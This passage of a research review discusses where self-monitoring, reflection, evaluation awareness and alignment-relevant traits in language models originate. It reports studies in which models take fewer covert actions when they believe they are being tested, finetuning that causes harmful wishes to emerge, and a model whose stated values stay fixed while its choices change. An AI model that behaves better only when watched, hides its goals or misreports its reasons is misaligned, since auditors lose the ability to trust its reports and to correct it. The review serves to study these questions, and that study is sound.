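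The answer therefore depends on what score someone requires and how long a program they allow. If an 8-point difference and a program under a megabyte are enough, DPO unlocked detection in Olmo's base model. If unlocking means reaching the tuned Gemma's level with a few kilobytes, nobody has shown it in any base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold because they see no principled way to choose one.

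A short program also does not prove the strict elicitation hypothesis, which requires the pathway to exist already in the base model. The measure counts the information in the training examples, not how much of the model's computation training changes, and a few thousand examples can alter billions of weights. An ability can therefore be superficial by this measure and still depend on a mechanism that the base model lacked.

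### The same dispute about reasoning

Researchers disagree in much the same way about reasoning, where they have run more direct comparisons because answers are easy to check. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, described reflection as emerging during RL. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested for it earlier in training, by giving 40 partly pretrained OLMo 2 checkpoints worked solutions that contained errors, followed by the word "Wait". In 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, the model reached the right answer at least once. When the errors came from the model's own earlier attempts, it did so in 154 of 240.

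One success per dataset is an easy standard to meet, although the tests on the model's own errors were deliberately hard, using only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly. With more pretraining, models admitted their own errors more often, and the correlation with the logarithm of training compute ranged from 0.49 to 0.88 across datasets. Corrections increased less consistently, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.69. Every solution contained an error, so the tests could not measure how often models would doubt a correct answer. A model that always doubted the previous answer would appear reflective on this measure, much as a base model that often answers "yes" can appear good at detecting injections.

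Post-trained models can also reflect on their answers without correcting much. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models that kept working after reaching an answer. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17 to 48% of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points to accuracy. Some of the unchanged answers were already correct, so a low correction rate does not prove that the models weren't checking their work.

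Kang and colleagues also finetuned two smaller models on solutions with different amounts of reflection. Training on six candidate answers per solution instead of one raised the accuracy of the models' first answers by 3.75 points on average, but increased the gain from later corrections by only 0.3 points.

The best-known argument for elicitation in reasoning comes from repeated sampling. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, counted a problem as solved if at least one of many attempts was correct. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers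 read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that RL mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

This test cannot settle the question for self-monitoring. A model that says "yes" at random half the time has a 97% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly at least once in five attempts. To detect injections, a model must answer differently on trials with and without one, and extra attempts cannot create that difference.

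Other experiments make small changes to a base model's output and measure how much of RL's benefit this recovers. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a reply can make a base model perform nearly as well as its RL-trained version. The cue works because of associations in the training data, and the researchers could make an arbitrary token trigger reasoning instead by changing that data. Because the cue is so short, the result fits even a strict definition of unlocking, at least for the problems they tested.

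The opening accounts for less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Qwen3-4B on AIME (Zhang and colleagues) | Accuracy with one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
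| Base model, with the RL model's token wherever their first choices differ | 18.4% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% |

The two models' top choices differed at only about 4% of positions, and using the RL model's choices there recovered 90.5% of its advantage. Most of the gain came after the opening word. Inserting "Wait" by rule made the base model much worse, so copying reflective wording is not enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL may sharpen a model's sense of when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, part of what RL adds is a kind of self-monitoring, though they did not test this directly.

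Their results also complicate the argument from repeated sampling. With 256 attempts, the base and RL-trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, while the combination solved 67.5%. The RL model's choices therefore helped more than its own results over many attempts suggested. The researchers do not claim that RL created solutions the base model could never have found, since a finite number of attempts cannot show that the base model would never find them.

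RL can also raise scores by making existing answers easier to grade. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traced how RL changed the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The features RL strengthened mostly concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps. When answers had to follow the required format, steering the original model with these features raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL-trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed only modestly when grading ignored the format.

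Training for 2,000 more steps did improve the reasoning, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found features that the model needed for arithmetic, but adding them to the original model recovered little of the gain from RL. The original model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows what RL adds to an assistant. Other researchers they cite report that prolonged RL extends the range of problems a model can solve, and this is still disputed.

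The evidence on reasoning leans towards elicitation, but it is only a limited guide to self-monitoring. Pretraining text contains many worked solutions, including some in which people notice and correct mistakes, but almost no accurate reports by a language model about its own activations. A model could therefore learn in pretraining when to write "Wait, that's wrong", but it would have no comparable opportunity to learn when to report that someone had altered its activations.

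## Where alignment-relevant properties come from

Developers want assistants to be honest about their uncertainty and accurate about themselves. They also want to know whether a model can tell a safety test from ordinary use, because such a model may behave well only during the test. Where these properties come from determines which part of training developers should change and what auditors should examine.

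### What follows from each hypothesis

If a model inherits a property from pretraining, the pretraining data matters most. Developers can look for the property in the base model, then check that post-training has not damaged it. The assistant's activations may encode information that its answers leave out, so auditors should probe them before concluding that the information is missing. If post-training creates the property, the training method and examples matter most, and each checkpoint needs its own test because a result from one is weak evidence about the next.

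Suppose a company wants its medical assistant to warn users when it is guessing a drug dose. Under the elicitation hypothesis, the company should first train a probe on the base model to see whether its activations separate right doses from wrong ones. If they do, a modest number of training examples may be enough to teach the model to turn that difference into a warning. Under the acquisition hypothesis, the probe's result predicts little about whether the trained model will warn users, and switching from DPO to RL could create the warning or remove it.

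Similar reasoning applies to situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is being trained, tested or used. If this knowledge comes from documents about AI, developers could limit it by filtering those documents, but filtering would achieve little if it comes from RL. In the seven cases, signals about knowledge mostly appeared early in training and reliable reports mostly appeared late, so developers probably have to attend to both phases.

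### Simulation, persona selection and enaction

In 2022, a writer known as janus proposed that base models are simulators with no identity of their own. On this view, as Asvin G. and Lindsey summarise it, post-training picks out the Assistant without giving the network any special attachment to it. If so, a simulator's statements about itself should depend on which character is speaking. It could write a confident surgeon or a doubtful student equally well, whatever it knew about medicine. It could still carry accurate signals about its own predictions, because such signals help it predict text.

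Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), have since developed this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches the network many characters and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would explain why finetuning a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. It would also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors".

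If this account is right, an assistant's self-report describes the character as the network represents it, and the ability to give such reports comes largely from predicting how people describe their own minds. The report would be accurate about the network only where what is true of the character is also true of the network. For example, an assistant that says it dislikes a task may be describing something that affects its replies, but when it explains how it added two numbers, it may be giving the method a person would use rather than the one the network used.

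Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that post-training changes how the network relates to the Assistant character, turning simulation into what they call enaction. Post-training normally trains the model only on the Assistant's words, and often selects them for their results instead of their likelihood. A model trained this way could benefit from distinguishing its own words from others, because its words become part of its next input. If they are right, the model should recognise its own text, settle on plans before writing and produce less random output. Self-monitoring would be partly new, and strongest in the Assistant role.

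Assistants have low entropy on their own text, which fits enaction, although the low entropy appeared before any RL. It is also compatible with persona selection, since a network with a sharply defined character should be able to predict that character's words well.

A coin-toss experiment is harder to reconcile with a pure simulator. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin toss decided whether the Assistant would be asked to solve a dice problem (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured whichever result led to the task the Assistant preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. The Assistant's preferences were therefore affecting what the model wrote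 as the user. The network itself may have taken on those preferences, or the Assistant's traits may simply carry over to other characters.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make inheritance look more common than it is. Minder and colleagues compared base and tuned models and found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the tuned model, but such features include some for questions about the model's emotions. Self-report may therefore be an area where post-training adds more than usual.

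### How much of the Assistant the base model contains

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant in the activations of three tuned models. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as engineer, bard and ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. On the leading direction, the default Assistant lay close to one end, near roles such as reviewer and consultant, with bards and ghosts towards the other end. This led them to define:

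Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations when playing other roles

The base version of Gemma 2 27B produced nearly identical directions when it read the tuned model's replies. This shows that the base model could distinguish the roles, but not that it used the same directions when writing. Steering provides better evidence. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the Assistant end of the axis and let them complete openings such as "My job is to". The models wrote more about being therapists or consultants and less about religious callings. The researchers conclude that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters, and that post-training later adds the association with being an AI.

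*Who Put the I in AI?* reports a matching change in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The base model wrote 0.065 passages as an AI for every passage that referred to an AI in the third person. In the finished assistant, the ratio was 1.95. About three-quarters of the base model's first-person passages came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. Post-training made the model talk as a chatbot, using what it had already learned in pretraining about how chatbots talk. This may help explain why reports appear later than signals, since a base model may not take "you" in a question to mean itself.

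### Changing how pretraining describes AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves when told it is an AI. The researchers compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on an ordinary corpus of 550 billion tokens and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents chose harmful actions for one model and responsible actions for the other. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI and gave it a choice of two actions. In one question, it could design its successor to be loyal to its developers' goals or to its own.

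| Misaligned choices by base models | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Responsible AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI, even on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model whose training data included documents about responsible AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus.

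Later training can change these early effects, though. After post-training, the model trained on text about harmful AIs was less misaligned than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. Timing also mattered less than one might expect. When Tice and colleagues added the examples of responsible AIs only in the last 1% of base training, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples appeared throughout. A developer could therefore try further training an existing base model on such examples.

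The test questions were simple, and a choice between two options may show only what the model predicts an AI would do. Each condition had only one training run, and post-training did not include RL.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly such training holds in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs, and trained the base model of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a fair-allocation charter. After basic instruction tuning, they finetuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those assignments with ones that favoured saving money cut this to 13%.

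In conversation, however, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often, so an auditor who only interviewed them would have learned about the values in their documents but missed the change in their choices.

The training method also mattered. In a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the final finetuning used example answers, but by only 8 points when it used RL without written reasoning. Developers have reported conflicting results on whether the effects of such documents last through later training. Baines and colleagues cite work by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, in which the effects survived RL, and work by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, in which they tended to disappear during reasoning training.

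### Noticing a test

Models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Bharadwaj and Kirk, who tracked how often Olmo 3 made such remarks over the course of its training. They were very rare throughout pretraining, became much more common with SFT, fell with DPO and rose again with RL. Aranguri and Bloom had already found that extending only the RL stage roughly doubled their frequency. In a closely related Olmo model, DPO was the stage that made reports of planted concepts informative, so the same kind of training can make a model reveal more about one thing and less about another.

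A model may recognise tests even if it never mentions them, so DPO may have made such mentions less frequent without reducing recognition. A comparison of 37 open-weight models found an internal signal of testing that was distinct from the models' ability to say when they were being tested. That ability depended mostly on whether questions were formatted like a benchmark, and more on instruction tuning than on model size.

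A model's awareness that it is being tested can change the behaviour auditors want to measure. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being evaluated. In another study, finetuning on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, even though the models never mentioned being tested. Auditors therefore cannot rule out test awareness by searching a model's output for remarks about it.

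### Training models to deny or affirm inner states

In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) measures denials of inner states in 115 models and argues that training models to make these denials undermines trust in their other self-reports. If a model denies having preferences while its choices reveal them, people have less reason to trust what it says about its intentions or capabilities.

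Persona selection could explain this. A network trained to deny an inner state may learn to model the Assistant as having the state and lying about it, and the dishonesty may then spread to other subjects. For the same reason, Marks and colleagues would rather train an assistant to say that it can't reveal its confidential instructions than to pretend it doesn't know them. The spread of dishonesty from denials of inner states is still a prediction. There is more direct evidence that post-training can suppress accurate reports. Weakening the tuned Gemma's tendency to refuse made it report many more planted concepts.

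Training models to affirm inner states carries the opposite risk. When asked whether it was conscious, the small OLMo 2 assistant in *Who Put the I in AI?* said no in 23 of 25 replies. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. When asked only for a one-word answer without hedging, it said yes 9 times. The wording of the prompt changed the answers, and nothing suggests that it also changed whether the model was conscious. The paper concludes that neither trained denials nor trained affirmations can be used as evidence.

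Intervention experiments have not settled whether models are sincere when they claim to have experiences or when they deny it. Berg and colleagues found that suppressing features linked to deception and role-play made models claim experiences far more often, which could mean that the denials were insincere. *Who Put the I in AI?* offers another explanation, which is that the models revert to describing themselves the way people do in pretraining text.

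The problem is easier for states that researchers can check. They can reward a model for reporting a planted concept when there is one and for denying it when there is none, which makes always answering "yes" or always answering "no" a poor strategy. Perez and Long proposed training introspection on checkable questions of this kind to make self-reports more reliable in general. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models are still far from this goal.

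Even if the training worked, accuracy might not carry over to questions about consciousness. Nobody knows the correct answers to those questions, so training on them cannot reward accuracy, though it can teach the assistant a policy for responding. One honest policy is a canned reply, an option that Marks and colleagues list, in which the assistant says that the matter is unclear and that its developers trained it to give this response.

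### When a self-report is evidence in an audit

A model can copy convincing self-descriptions from its training text, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem. *Who Put the I in AI?* therefore sets two conditions for treating a self-report as evidence. The "I" must refer to the system that produces the report, and the report must depend on the state it describes.

Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, sets a stricter standard, under which a model's report should match its behaviour or mechanisms, and changing either the report or the behaviour should change the other. The model should also have privileged access. For example, if developers train a medical assistant to stop deferring to users' guesses, it should also stop reporting that it defers. The charter-following clerk fails this test because its account of its choices stayed the same when the choices changed.

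An auditor could drop the requirement for privileged access, because a model's report is still useful if it is accurate and easy to obtain, even if an outsider could have produced it. Privileged access matters when the auditor is looking for something that behavioural tests have not revealed, such as a hidden goal.

Auditors can measure the error rates of a model's self-reports by planting states in it. Even at the higher injection strength, the tuned Gemma 3 27B missed most injections, but it raised no false alarms. A "yes" from this model is therefore much stronger evidence than a "no". If half of all trials contain an injection, a "no" only lowers the probability of one from 50% to 38%, while a "yes" makes it almost certain. These rates apply only to that checkpoint, prompt and kind of state, so an auditor would have to measure them again after further training.

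Interviewing a model can change which character answers. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in philosophical conversations about AI. Pressing a model to reflect on its own processes was one of the main causes. Auditors who ask about inner states may therefore hear from a different character than the one users normally meet. They could track the model's position on the axis during the interview and give less weight to answers outside its usual range. Prefills cause a related problem. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that a model's behaviour after a prefill is not the same as its natural behaviour.

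A network might deceive without playing a character who lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to say it doesn't know what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice as lying, or it could switch to Bob for those questions, and Bob would be telling the truth. A probe for dishonesty might miss the switch, but a probe for facts about the Olympics could still find them in the network.

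### Values may have a different origin

Good self-monitoring is compatible with any values. A model that can tell when it is being tested could use that ability to hide bad behaviour, and a well-meaning model could be badly calibrated.

The two may also come from different parts of training. The Assistant's helpful character seems to draw on people in the pretraining text, while models gave informative reports of planted concepts only with preference training. The evidence about values alone is mixed. The effects of training on text about responsible AIs survived SFT and DPO, but 164 examples overrode the clerk's charter. Tice and colleagues found that their method did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow finetuning on narrowly harmful examples.

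Their four models would allow a direct test of the connection because they share an architecture and their rates of misaligned choices range from 9% to 51%. Researchers could compare how well calibrated the base models are and how well their activations separate known names from unknown ones. After post-training, they could compare how often each model's answers express uncertainty. Similar scores would suggest that training can change a model's choices without changing its self-monitoring. A difference would be harder to interpret, because stories about responsible AIs may also show the AIs expressing uncertainty.
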